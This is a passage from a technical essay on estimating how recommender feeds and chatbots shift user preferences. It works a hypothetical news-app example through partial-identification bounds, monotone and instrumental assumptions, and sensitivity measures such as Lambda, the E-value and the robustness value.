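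*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) divides models of preference change into those that researchers take from psychology or the study of opinions and those learned from data. Its examples of learned models are the one by Carroll and colleagues and a 2023 model by Wang and colleagues that learns a causal graph of the factors that influence preferences. No study since then appears to have compared a learned model's predictions of preference change with what real users of a recommender later said they wanted.

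*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared what persuades people with what persuades language models, although it concerns beliefs more than preferences. It used online discussions in which the person who started the thread confirmed whether a reply had changed their view. People and models agreed on the strongest cues, but novel content and assertive language swayed people more, while the models gave more weight to formatting and closeness to the topic. All the models became more resistant to persuasion when asked to observe the person from outside instead of playing the part. An assessor who uses a language model as a stand-in for users could therefore get a different estimate of the shift by rewording the prompt.

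*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) is more encouraging. The study collected people's reports of their beliefs during a conversation as well as before and after it. A simulated person whose explicit belief was updated with each message scored 81 for resemblance to humans, close to a human reference score of 80, while prompted language models scored 64.

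A direct check on preferences would need repeated answers from the same people. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes such a dataset, in which people rated the same 52 items in seven surveys and forecast their own later ratings. Researchers could use it to test how well a model predicts ordinary drift. To measure a feed's effect, they would also need a record of what each person saw.

### What predictive checks can find

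The easiest check is to keep some logged histories out of training and see how well the model predicts the choices in them. When Carroll and colleagues deliberately gave their model a wrong choice rule, its predictions of these choices got worse as the rule got further from the truth. An assessor could therefore compare several rules and discard those that predict badly. The estimated preferences stayed close to those of an ideal calculation when the rule was moderately wrong, but this is reassuring only about the kind of error they tested.

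Held-out choices come from the old policy, though, and each prediction covers one step, so a model can score well on this test and still have a large error in the shift, as the simulation showed. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with real shoppers on a large Asian e-commerce platform. Zhao and colleagues compared several simulators by how often each picked the same next action as the real shopper, and by how well each reproduced a live trial of two ranking policies. Two simulators had nearly the same next-action accuracy, 32% and 31%, but the first reproduced 71% of the difference in click rates between the policies and the second reproduced 19%. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overstated the difference by factors of about 1.6 and 2.2. The simulator that did best was Zhao and colleagues' own, and they tested only one pair of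 policies, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

Another check is to train several models, called an ensemble, separately on the same logs and see where their predictions diverge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as a way to measure a model's uncertainty. The predictions would probably diverge for ten similar slates in a row, because the logs contain so little data on such sequences. But the models share the same data and usually the same choice rule, so they can all make the same wrong prediction.

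Evaluating a model on data from a policy absent from its training data, as Hsu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did, is a much harder test. It can expose failures on new histories and, if it runs long enough, errors that grow over time. It works well for clicks because the platform records them, but doing the same for preferences requires asking users.

Some evaluations take place entirely inside the learned model. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) changed five-star ratings in users' histories to one star and confirmed that the predicted engagement responded. It then ran recommendation policies against the model for ten rounds, and the policy trained with the model's help earned the highest reward. The first test shows that the model reacts to a user's history, but real users might have reacted differently. The paper calls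 the model a useful proxy and not an oracle. A policy trained on a model may also learn to exploit its errors, and a score from the same model would not reveal that.

### A hidden cause can leave every prediction intact

In the original version of the news app, before any lottery, 60% of exposed users and 40% of the others preferred sensational news, and an unrecorded appetite for conflict could explain the whole gap. Suppose the app trains a model on half of these users and tests it on the rest. The best possible prediction from the recorded data is a 60% chance that an exposed user prefers sensational news and a 40% chance that any other user does. The average loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome) is then 0.673 per user. This loss is the same whether the ranking caused the entire gap or none of it, because the held-out users came to their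 feeds in the same way as the users in the training data.

The two cases differ only once the app gives everybody the new ranking. The model then predicts that 60% of users will prefer sensational news. If the appetite for conflict explains the gap, the true figure is 50% on either feed, because half of all users have the appetite, and 80% of those users prefer such news, compared with 20% of the rest. An ensemble would not help, because every member would learn the same 60% and 40%.

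*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that when a hidden cause affects which items the old system showed, its logs cannot determine the bias of methods that evaluate a new recommender by reweighting them. The bias depends on the true probabilities with which the old system showed each item, and nobody observes these when a hidden cause affects them. In experiments on synthetic data, estimates were severely biased and existing diagnostics did not detect this. The simulation by Carroll and colleagues has no hidden cause of this kind, because the logged slates did not depend on the users. On a real platform, a hidden cause could add to the errors found in that simulation or partly cancel them.

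A trial that assigns feeds by lottery would reveal the error in the news app, since both groups would come out at 50%. Data from a second policy helps much less if the same appetite also drew people to that policy's feed. Namkoong and colleagues write that evaluating a new policy from logs is generally impossible if hidden causes can be arbitrarily strong, so without a lottery the assessor has to assume something about the hidden cause.

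## Bounds without assumptions about hidden causes, and what each assumption buys

An assessor who has only logs can first bound the system's effect while allowing for hidden causes of any kind and strength. Manski's 1990 method does this by treating the outcomes nobody observed as missing data. The analyst fills them in with their lowest and highest possible values and reports the range of effects that result. The analyst can then add assumptions one at a time to narrow the range.

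### Filling in what nobody observed

In the original news app, 5,000 users had heavy exposure to the new ranking and 5,000 saw a random feed, but users were not randomly assigned to these groups. Of the exposed users, 3,000 prefer sensational news. Nobody observed what the other 5,000 would have preferred under the ranking. If all 10,000 had been heavily exposed, the share preferring sensational news would have been between 30%, if none of the other 5,000 preferred it, and 80%, if all of them did.

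Now suppose nobody had been given the ranking. The 2,000 unexposed users who prefer sensational news would still prefer it, and anywhere from zero to 5,000 of the exposed users might too. The share who prefer it would therefore be between 20% and 70%.

The shift is the share with the ranking minus the share without it. It could be as low as 30 − 70 = −40 points or as high as 80 − 20 = 60 points. Both extremes are possible, because the two sets of missing outcomes belong to different people, so the bounds are sharp. In general, let $e$ be the fraction of users with the ranking, $q_1$ the share of them who prefer sensational news, and $q_0$ the share among everyone else. Then

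$$-\left[e(1-q_1) + (1-e)\,q_0\right] \;\le\; \text{shift} \;\le\; e\,q_1 + (1-e)(1-q_0)$$

The upper end is the fraction of users whose observed preference fits a ranking that pushes everyone towards sensational news. Here those are the 3,000 exposed users who prefer it and the 3,000 unexposed users who don't, which is 60% of the total. The other 40% fit a ranking that pushes everyone away, which puts the lower end at −40 points. Every user is in one group or the other, so the interval is always 100 points wide. Without any data the shift could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, so the logs halve the range, as Manski points out.

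The interval also always contains zero because, whatever the logs contain, every user might have ended up with the same preference on the other feed. These bounds alone can never show that a shift occurred. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, derives the same result for any outcome with a known lowest and highest value.

More users would not narrow the interval. Neither would splitting users by age or country, since the interval within each group is also 100 points wide, and so is the average of those intervals. Adding a third feed widens the interval. If a third of users had the new ranking, a third the random feed and a third the previous ranking, Molinari's formula gives a width of 133 points for the comparison between the new ranking and the random feed, because more of the relevant outcomes are missing.

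The method also requires the outcome to have a minimum and a maximum. A preference rated from 1 to 7 gives an interval six points wide. The measure $D$ has no such limits, so to use the method an assessor would have to limit how strong a preference can be.

### Assuming that the ranking never puts anyone off

Suppose the assessor assumes that the ranking makes no one like sensational news less. Economists call this assumption monotone treatment response. Because it applies to each person, every unexposed user who prefers sensational news would also have preferred it under the ranking, and every exposed user who doesn't prefer it would not have preferred it on the random feed either.

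If everyone had the ranking, the 3,000 exposed users and the 2,000 unexposed users who already prefer sensational news would all prefer it, so the share would be at least 50%. If nobody had the ranking, the share would be at most 50%. The shift is now between 0 and 60 points. The lower end is zero because the assessor assumed that the shift could not be negative, so it is not evidence of a positive shift.

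A weaker version of the assumption, that the ranking puts off at most 5% of users, may be easier to defend. It implies that the shift ($b - c$ in the earlier table of user types) is at least −5 points.

### Assuming that keener people got the ranking

The assessor might also assume that, if everyone had seen the same feed, the people who got the ranking would have been at least as keen on sensational news, on average, as those who didn't, whichever feed it was. Manski and Pepper (2000) introduced this assumption, called monotone treatment selection, in *Monotone Instrumental Variables, with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*. It concerns group averages, so individual exceptions don't violate it.

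After a month, 60% of users on the ranking and 40% of users on the random feed prefer sensational news. By this assumption, the random-feed users are the less keen group, so at most 60% of them would have preferred sensational news on the ranking. The share if everyone had the ranking is therefore at most 60%. Likewise, at least 40% of the ranking users would have preferred sensational news on the random feed, so the share if nobody had the ranking is at least 40%. So the ranking raised the share by at most 60 − 40 = 20 points, which is the naive estimate.

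| Assumption | Share if everyone had the ranking | Share if nobody did | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% to 80% | 20% to 70% | −40 to 60 |
| Ranking never puts anyone off | 50% to 80% | 20% to 50% | 0 to 60 |
| Exposed users at least as keen | 30% to 60% | 40% to 70% | −40 to 20 |
| Both of these | 50% to 60% | 40% to 50% | 0 to 20 |
| Exposed users at most as keen | 60% to 80% | 20% to 40% | 20 to 60 |

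In the first version of the example, the appetite for conflict fits both monotone assumptions, and the true shift of zero is at the lower end of the combined interval.

The last row reverses the assumption about who got the ranking. If the company gave the ranking mainly to people who had shown little interest in the news, hoping to win them back, the naive estimate would be the lower end of the interval, and the assessor could conclude that the ranking shifted preferences by at least 20 points. The same logs therefore support "at most 20" or "at least 20", depending on how the company chose whom to expose. An assessor should ask the company about this before calculating anything.

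Manski and Pepper (2008) warn in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* against confusing monotone response with monotone selection. Monotone response is an assumption about what a feed does to a person, while monotone selection is an assumption about which people get the feed. The two are easy to mix up because "people with more exposure like sensational news more" could describe either.

### When the assumptions are believable

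Monotone selection is often plausible for a personalised feed. Recommenders usually show more sensational stories to people who open them, so the heavily exposed users were probably keener on such stories from the start. The assumption is less plausible if the company launched the ranking among new customers or people about to leave. It is hard to defend if records from before the launch show that the exposed users opened fewer sensational stories than the others. A better test is to take a random sample of the users who would otherwise have got the ranking and give them the random feed for a month instead. If fewer than 40% of them then prefer sensational news, the assumption is false.

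Monotone response is less plausible for a feed, since people can tire of sensational news. A trial could contradict it. For example, if people over 60 were less likely to prefer sensational news on the ranked feed than on the random one, the ranking must have put some of them off.

Logs cannot be used to show that either assumption alone is false, but they can show that the two are not both true. If both hold, exposed users must be at least as likely as the others to prefer sensational news. If 40% of exposed users and 60% of the others had preferred it, at least one assumption would have been wrong. Passing this test is only weak support, since the groups can also differ in the expected direction when both assumptions are false.

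For a chatbot, the assessor must first decide what counts as more exposure. Suppose a company wants to know whether heavy use of a companion chatbot makes people prefer its company to that of friends. Users decide for themselves how long to talk to it, and people who already preferred its company probably talk longer, so monotone selection seems reasonable. It would be less reasonable if some people were heavy users only because a school or employer required it. Under monotone response, heavy use never makes anyone keener on seeing friends, which is doubtful because a shy person might practise conversation with the chatbot and then go out more.

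The assumption that a chatbot shifts every user in the same direction is even less plausible for political opinions if the chatbot tends to agree with whoever is using it, because it would then push left-wing users to the left and right-wing users to the right. The assessor could instead measure whether each user became firmer in the view she started with. That change might be in the same direction for every user, but measuring it requires a record of her starting view, and the assumption would still fail for anyone the chatbot talked out of her opinion.

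Exposure can also vary in amount, and an assessor might assume diminishing returns, meaning that each extra hour changes a preference by no more than the hour before. Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, made this assumption about the effect of schooling on wages. Adding it to the two monotone assumptions substantially lowered the upper bound, to within the range of earlier point estimates that had assumed a linear relationship. The assumption would be risky for feeds. If preferences can settle at either of two points, as in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a little more exposure near the boundary between them could have a large effect.

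### Using a staggered launch or older records

Some assumptions can raise the lower end of the interval above zero without specifying the direction of the effect. Suppose the company launched the ranking in the north before the south, so that 90% of northern users and 10% of southern users had it during the month. In both regions, 60% of exposed users and 40% of unexposed users prefer sensational news.

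The assessor assumes that people in the two regions would end up with the same preferences on average if they had the same feed. If everyone had the ranking, the northern data put the share between 54% and 64%, and the southern data put it between 6% and 96%. Both ranges must contain the common value, so it is between 54% and 64%. By the same reasoning, the share if nobody had the ranking is between 36% and 46%, the range from the southern data. The shift is therefore between 8 and 28 percentage points.

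Economists call region an instrumental variable here. The assumption would fail if, for example, a scandal in the north had made sensational news more appealing there. Molinari notes that the data contradict the assumption if the ranges for the same feed don't overlap across regions.

Manski and Pepper's 2000 article weakens this idea by assuming only an order among the groups instead of assuming that they are alike. For example, an assessor might assume that people who opened more sensational stories last year would be at least as inclined towards them on any feed. Each group's lower limit then also holds for every keener group, and its upper limit for every less keen one. The earlier working paper used aptitude test scores in this way to study how schooling affects wages. The scores alone narrowed the interval only a little, but combining them with monotone response and monotone selection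 gave "fairly tight bounds".

Records from before a system existed can help too. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to study whether doctors gave Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, at equal rates to high-risk patients of different races. Data from before the drug was available gave the risk of dying without it. In one of the paper's illustrations, 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those 50 would survive without treatment, so doctors treat at least 40 of the 90 who need it. This bound holds however strong the hidden causes are, provided the underlying risk has not changed.

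Byun and colleagues bound who received a treatment, whereas an assessor of a news app needs to know the treatment's effect, but the same kind of data would help. Suppose everyone had the random feed in the month before the ranking launched, and 45% preferred sensational news at the end of that month. If that share would have been the same a month later without the ranking, the unexposed half of users account for 20 of the 45 percentage points, and the exposed half would have accounted for the other 25. So half of the exposed users would have preferred sensational news anyway. Since 60% of them now do, the ranking raised the share among them by exactly 10 points. We still don't know how it would have affected the unexposed users, so the shift for the whole population is between −15 and 35 points.

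This relies entirely on the old figure staying the same, and an election between the two months could change it. An old figure below 20% or above 70% would have contradicted the assumption, because the new logs limit the figure to that range.

### The dispute over whether wide bounds are useful

Manski argues for reporting intervals partly because of researchers' incentives. Journals and colleagues reward strong findings, he says, and the public wants clear recommendations, so researchers are tempted to assume more than they can defend. People with the same data then reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions, and the data cannot show which conclusion is right.

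*Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), an econometrics blog post, argues that a single estimate requires certainty about its assumptions, while bounds can rest on assumptions that are easier to justify. *Bounds Estimation*, a textbook chapter, summarises Manski's view as preferring a range to "precisely estimated nonsense". Molinari's procedure starts with the data alone, then adds assumptions and reports how much each one narrows the bounds.

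Manski reports that the conventional wisdom among social scientists was that such intervals are too wide to act on. In the news app example, a company can't decide whether to withdraw a ranking if it knows only that the ranking's effect is between −40 and 60 points. Molinari accepts that the data alone do not determine even the direction of an effect, and she takes this as a reason to be open about the assumptions behind any stronger conclusion.

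That reply is sound, but it doesn't help the company until somebody adds assumptions that the company can defend. How far these must narrow the interval depends on the decision. If the company will tolerate a shift of up to 25 points towards sensational news, monotone selection alone justifies keeping the ranking, because it puts the upper end at 20. If the limit is 10 points, even the two monotone assumptions together can't settle whether to keep the ranking, because they leave an interval from 0 to 20. They also can't show that the ranking did any harm, because that interval includes zero.

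A narrow interval can be wrong if it depends on a false assumption. If the exposed users were less keen than the others, the true shift could be 40 points, but an assessor who assumed monotone selection would have reported at most 20.

In the mid-1980s, advocates of randomised trials responded to the weakness of non-experimental data by recommending that researchers stop analysing naturally occurring outcomes altogether. Manski called exclusive reliance on trials unwarranted, because trials are difficult to run and their results may not carry over to the settings that matter. The emergency changes to Facebook's feed in 2020 are an example of the second problem. Outside assessors also usually have no power to assign feeds.

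An assessor who suspects harm but has no lottery, staggered launch or usable older records needs another way to raise the lower bound above zero. One option is to allow for hidden causes but assume a limit on how strongly they could have influenced who got the ranking.

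## A sensitivity parameter for a single exposure

To set a limit on how strongly hidden causes influenced who got the ranking, an assessor needs some idea of what those causes might be. It isn't obvious that a feed has any, since the company's own software chose every slate and the company could in principle have recorded everything that went into the choice.

### Where hidden causes come from

Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, accept this principle but show how ordinary engineering undermines it. An analyst can safely leave out a feature the recommender ignored, but a feature it used becomes a hidden cause if left out.

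They simulated a team that makes this mistake by accident. The team adds a feature to its recommender and the click rate improves, but a day later it decides that the improvement isn't worth the extra complexity. It goes back to its old method, which was sound, but trains it on the latest log, where the dropped feature had helped choose the items. The new model picks the wrong item for some users, and the click rate falls. The rate recovers a day later, when the latest log comes from a recommender without the feature.

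The bias can last much longer in a trial of two recommenders. If only one version uses the extra feature and the company trains both on a pooled log, the other version stays biased for as long as the trial runs. Training each version on its own log removes the bias but leaves less data for each. A similar problem arises when one team predicts clicks and another predicts purchases after a click, since each team may leave out features that the other used.

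An outside assessor is in the same position as the careless team if the company hands over a log that omits any feature the recommender used. Merkov and colleagues studied clicks, but the argument also applies to preferences if the missing feature is related to how preferences develop.

*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* explains why routine checks miss this bias. An analyst who doesn't know how likely the old system was to show each item usually estimates this from how often the item appears in the log. One standard check compares these estimates with the same frequencies, so it passes automatically. In the paper's example, one item pleases 70% of all users, and another pleases everyone in a niche and nobody else. If half of all users belong to the niche, and the old system shows each group the item that suits it nine times in ten, the niche item pleases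 90% of the people who see it. It therefore looks like the better choice for everybody, although it would please only 50% of users if everyone saw it.

Users also decide part of their own exposure. Even a company that logs every feature of its ranking doesn't know why one person opens the app ten times a day and another once a week. Chatbot users choose nearly all of their exposure. The log may show that someone talked to a companion chatbot for two hours a night, but not that she had just moved to a city where she knew nobody.

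Such choices have misled medical researchers. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, recall a 1990 review which concluded that the available data strongly supported the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce lung cancer risk. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who received beta carotene. The likely explanation for the conflict is that people who choose to take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off already.

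### Two ways to limit a hidden cause

The two best-known limits both use odds, the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. If 60% of a group got the ranking, its odds of exposure were 1.5.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's limit, Γ (gamma), compares two users whose recorded data are identical. Their odds of exposure may differ by a factor of at most Γ, whatever else distinguishes them. Zhiqiang Tan proposed another limit in 2006, in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores*. His marginal sensitivity model compares a user's odds, given her recorded data and the hidden cause, with the odds given her recorded data alone. If $\pi$ now stands for the chance of exposure given the recorded data, and $\pi_u$ for the chance given the hidden cause as well, the limit Λ (lambda) requires

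$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_u/(1-\pi_u)}{\pi/(1-\pi)} \;\le\; \Lambda$$

In the news app, half of the users got the ranking, so each user's odds of exposure given the recorded data were 1. With Λ = 1.5, a hidden cause could have raised a user's odds as high as 1.5 or lowered them as low as two thirds, which puts the user's chance of exposure between 40% and 60%. The largest possible ratio between two users' odds is then 1.5 ÷ 0.667 = 2.25, so Γ is 2.25 for the same hidden cause.

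The gap arises because Γ compares the extremes with each other, while Λ compares each extreme with the average. Zhao and colleagues prove that a hidden cause within a given Λ is always within Γ = Λ². Conversely, a hidden cause that is within a given Γ and compatible with the data is also within Λ = Γ. A value of 2 is therefore a looser limit for Λ than for Γ. Some papers on Tan's model write Γ for his Λ, so readers have to check which one an author means.

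Γ suits studies that match each exposed person with a similar unexposed one. If Γ is 1.5, the chance that a particular member of the pair was the exposed one is between 40% and 60%. The analyst tests whether the observed differences could have arisen under any such chances if the exposure had no effect on anyone. To turn this test into a range for the effect, analysts usually assume that the effect is the same for everyone. That assumption is hard to believe for a feed, which may push some people towards sensational news and others away from it.

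Zhao and colleagues applied both limits to a US health survey, comparing 234 adults who had eaten more than 12 servings of fish in a month with 873 who had eaten at most one. High consumption was associated with more mercury in the blood. That conclusion held at a Λ of 2.72 but not at 7.39. In the matched analysis, it held at a Γ of 7.39. The two analyses largely agree, because a Γ of 7.39 is comparable to a Λ of 2.72, its square root.

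### From odds to bounds

Suppose the appetite for conflict made people more likely to get the ranking. People with the appetite are then over-represented among the exposed users. To work out what everyone would have preferred under the ranking, we have to give exposed users with the appetite a weight below one and other exposed users a weight above one. The correct weight is $w = \pi/\pi_u$. If people with the appetite had a 60% chance of exposure and the rest had 40%, the weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 and 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25.

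We don't know $\pi_u$, but Λ limits it. If the hidden cause multiplies the odds by $k$, a little algebra gives $w = \pi + (1-\pi)/k$. Since $k$ lies between 1/Λ and Λ, the weight must lie between

$$\alpha = \pi + \frac{1-\pi}{\Lambda} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta = \Lambda + \pi(1-\Lambda)$$

Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, uses these limits in a small linear program, a calculation that finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. He applies it at each step of a sequence of decisions. With a single exposure and a yes-or-no preference, the program has only two unknowns. Let $q$ be the share of exposed users who prefer sensational news, $w_1$ their average weight, and $w_0$ the average weight of the other exposed users. The program is

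$$\text{minimise or maximise } q\,w_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad q\,w_1 + (1-q)\,w_0 = 1, \quad \alpha \le w_0, w_1 \le \beta$$

The weights must average 1 because the exposed users together stand in for the whole population. The answer is the range of possible shares if everyone had the ranking:

$$\max\{\alpha q,\ 1-\beta(1-q)\} \;\le\; \text{share} \;\le\; \min\{\beta q,\ 1-\alpha(1-q)\}$$

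In the news app, $q$ is 60% and, with Λ = 1.5, the weights lie between 0.83 and 1.25. To find the lowest possible share, we give the users who prefer sensational news the smallest weight, so that they count for 0.6 × 0.83 = 50% of the population. The others make up the remaining 50% with a weight of 1.25, the largest allowed. To find the highest share, we give the others the smallest weight, so that they count for 0.4 × 0.83 = 33% of the population and the users who prefer sensational news count for 67%. The users who prefer sensational news can't have a weight of 1.25, because the others would then need a weight of 0.63, which is below the minimum.

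The same calculation for the unexposed users gives the share if nobody had the ranking. Here $q$ = 40% and $\pi$ is their chance of getting the random feed, which is also 0.5.

| Λ | Weights | Share if everyone had the ranking | Share if nobody did | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 to 1.10 | 56% to 63% | 37% to 44% | 12 to 27 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 to 1.25 | 50% to 67% | 33% to 50% | 0 to 33 |
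| 2 | 0.75 to 1.50 | 45% to 70% | 30% to 55% | −10 to 40 |
| No limit | 0.50 upwards | 30% to 80% | 20% to 70% | −40 to 60 |

The first row is the naive estimate, and the last row is the interval without assumptions. An assessor can therefore vary Λ to move gradually between trusting the comparison completely and not trusting it at all.

A finite Λ also gives finite bounds for a measure with no natural limits, such as $D$, provided that its average exists.

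### The tipping value

The tipping value is the smallest Λ at which the conclusion stops holding. The conclusion that the ranking raised the share has a tipping value of 1.5, because the interval reaches zero at Λ = 1.5. A hidden cause that gave some users a 60% chance of the ranking and others a 40% chance could have produced the whole gap if it also completely determined everyone's preference.

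Λ limits only the link between the hidden cause and exposure. The calculation assumes the worst about the cause's link with preferences, and few real causes would fit that assumption. The appetite for conflict in the first version of the example affected preferences without fully determining them, so it explained the whole gap only because two thirds of the people who had it got the ranking, which is odds of 2 rather than 1.5. The tipping value is therefore the smallest effect on exposure that would let a hidden cause explain the gap, and a typical cause would need a larger one.

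Each conclusion has its own tipping value. The claim that the ranking raised the share by more than 10 points tips at Λ = 1.25. If the company tolerates a shift of up to 25 points and says that the ranking is within this limit because the estimate is 20, that claim tips at only 1.14. The same logs can thus support "there was some shift" better than "the shift was tolerable", so an assessor should calculate the tipping value for the claim that somebody intends to act on.

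Allowing for sampling error lowers tipping values. Zhao and colleagues do this by resampling the original users many times and computing both ends of the interval in each sample. Their 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends to the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends. In the news app, with 5,000 users in each group, this would lower the tipping value for some shift from 1.5 to about 1.44. The method was less reliable in their simulations when some people had almost no chance of being in the observed group. With 200 people, intervals meant to miss the truth 10% of the time missed it up to 34% of the time. A highly personalised feed could easily create such conditions, because some users would almost never see certain content.

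Λ also has to hold for every user, so a few users can invalidate it, though this may not matter much. If an employer installed the new ranking on the phones of 1% of users, those users were certain to be exposed and no finite Λ is correct. But they can move the average shift by only about one point in either direction, so it would be better to bound this group separately and keep the limit for everyone else.

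### Sharp bounds

Zhao and colleagues' method divides by the total weight instead of requiring the weights to average 1. With Λ = 1.5, it gives an interval of 0 to 38 points for the news app. The upper end relies on weights that average 1.08, so 5,000 exposed users would have to represent 108% of the population.

Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, show that this excess can be arbitrarily large when there are recorded data. The weights must average 1 within every group of users with the same recorded data, not only overall. In one of their examples, exposure is a coin toss and the outcome is a recorded feature plus noise. If the feature varies three times as much as the noise, the older interval is more than three times as wide as it needs to be. A tipping value calculated from such loose bounds can make a conclusion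 seem more fragile than it is.

Recording users' initial preferences can narrow the interval a great deal. Suppose the app had asked everyone about their preferences before the month began, and half of the users in each initial group then got the ranking. Suppose also that the answers matched those in the randomised trial (90% with the ranking against 70% without it among users who already preferred sensational news, and 30% against 10% among the rest). Applying the formula above within each group gives a shift of 12.5 to 29 points at Λ = 1.5, instead of 0 to 33. The tipping value rises from 1.5 to 3.

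Knowing what people wanted at the start leaves less of the gap for a hidden cause to explain. To produce the rest, a hidden cause would have to triple the odds of exposure among people who began with the same preference. Dorn and Guo describe the extreme case, in which the recorded data and the exposure predict the outcome perfectly and the effect is point-identified however large Λ is.

With many recorded features, almost no two users match on all of them, so an analyst can't work group by group. For a yes-or-no preference, she can fit a model that predicts $q$ and $\pi$ for each user, apply the formula, and average the results. For a continuous preference, the worst case gives the weight β to all outcomes above a cut-off and α to those below it. The cut-off is the Λ/(Λ+1) quantile of outcomes among exposed users with the same recorded data, which is the 60th percentile when Λ is 1.5.

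Dorn and Guo's method, quantile balancing, estimates this cut-off for every user. It then finds the most extreme weighted average in which the weighted exposed users have the same average cut-off as the population. Dorn and Guo prove that this one requirement gives the same interval as imposing all of the infinitely many requirements implied by the data. If the model for the cut-offs is wrong, the interval is too wide rather than too narrow in large samples.

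Their confidence interval may still be too narrow in small samples. With 500 simulated users, one version of the 90% interval contained the true range only about 85% of the time. Their guarantees for the estimates also assume a continuous outcome, although the formulas for the bounds also hold for yes-or-no outcomes.

Dorn and Guo also show that we may subtract the two ranges from each other, as the table does. Under Tan's model, the same hidden cause can always make the share with the ranking as low as possible and the share without it as high as possible, so the intervals in the last column are sharp.

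*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) extends sharp bounds to rules that give different exposures to different people. Suppose the app gave the ranking only to users who already preferred sensational news, and the random feed to the rest. With Λ = 1.5, between 87.5% and 91.7% of the first group would prefer sensational news at the end, as would between 8.3% and 12.5% of the second group. The overall share would be between 48% and 52%. The method also allows more than two exposures, so an assessor could compare several rankings or several levels of chatbot use.

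Their estimator is efficient, meaning it has the lowest possible variance for an unbiased estimator of the bound. It also avoids a search over weights that can be unstable when some exposures are rare. These advantages would make little difference for the news app, which has 5,000 users in each group and one recorded answer. They matter when an assessor has many recorded features and few people with a given exposure.

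### The E-value

A quite different summary needs only published percentages. Freidling and Zhao (2023), in *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations*, credit the E-value to a 2016 proposal by Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele, which generalises the argument that Cornfield and colleagues made about smoking. It limits both links of the hidden cause. Let $r_E$ be the number of times more common the hidden cause is among exposed users than among the others. Let $r_P$ be the number of times more likely people with the hidden cause are to prefer sensational news. The hidden cause can then inflate the ratio of the two shares by a factor of at most

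$$\frac{r_E\, r_P}{r_E + r_P - 1}$$

In the news app the ratio is 60% ÷ 40% = 1.5. The E-value is the strength at which a hidden cause with $r_E = r_P$ could just account for this ratio. With RR for the observed ratio, solving the equation gives

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} = 1.5 + \sqrt{0.75} \approx 2.37$$

So a hidden cause could explain the whole gap if it was 2.37 times as common among exposed users and made people 2.37 times as likely to prefer sensational news. If one of these links is weaker, the other must be stronger. The appetite for conflict in the first example is only twice as common among exposed users, but people who have it are four times as likely to prefer sensational news. By the formula, such a cause could inflate the ratio by up to 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6, which is enough to explain the gap, so an assessor would be wrong to dismiss it because 2 is below 2.37.

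John Ioannidis and two colleagues argued in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019 that the E-value adds no information to the effect estimate, because it rises steadily with the estimate. They also objected that no general rule can determine which E-values are large enough. VanderWeele, Ding and Maya Mathur replied in the same journal that the critics had misinterpreted the E-value.

The critics are right that an E-value is only a translation of the ratio, but it can still be useful, because people find it easier to think about how strong a hidden cause would have to be than about how much bias might lie behind a ratio of 1.5. The formula holds for any pair of values for the two links, equal or not, but reporting a single number encourages readers to treat 2.37 as a threshold that each link must pass. A high E-value also isn't evidence that no strong hidden cause exists.

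The E-value also depends on how the analyst words the outcome. Among users who already preferred sensational news, 90% of the exposed and 70% of the unexposed still prefer it at the end, so the ratio is 1.29 and the E-value is 1.9. If we count the users who don't prefer it, the shares are 10% and 30%, the ratio is 3 and the E-value is 5.4, even though the users and the 20-point gap are the same. The tipping value of Λ for this group is 3 with either wording.

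### The robustness value

For preferences measured as a score, such as a rating from 1 to 7, analysts often estimate a shift by linear regression. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, describe the strength of a hidden cause by how much variation it explains. Freidling and Zhao give a version of the formula that keeps track of the direction of the bias. Ignoring direction, the size of the bias is

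$$|R_P|\;\frac{|R_E|}{\sqrt{1-R_E^2}}\;\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_E}$$

The hidden cause explains a share $R_E^2$ of the variation in exposure that the recorded data leave unexplained. It also explains a share $R_P^2$ of the variation in preferences that the recorded data and the exposure leave unexplained. Statisticians call these shares partial $R^2$ values. The last term, which can be calculated from the data, compares how much preferences and exposure vary after those adjustments.

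The robustness value is the share of both that a hidden cause would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero, assuming the two shares are equal. In the news app, the last term is 0.98 if we score a preference for sensational news as 1 and any other preference as 0. Setting both shares to $r$ and the bias to 0.2 gives $r/\sqrt{1-r} = 0.204$, so the robustness value is 18%.

As with the E-value, one share can fall below this number if the other is far enough above it. The appetite for conflict explains 11% of the variation in exposure and 33% of the remaining variation in preferences, and it accounts for the whole gap.

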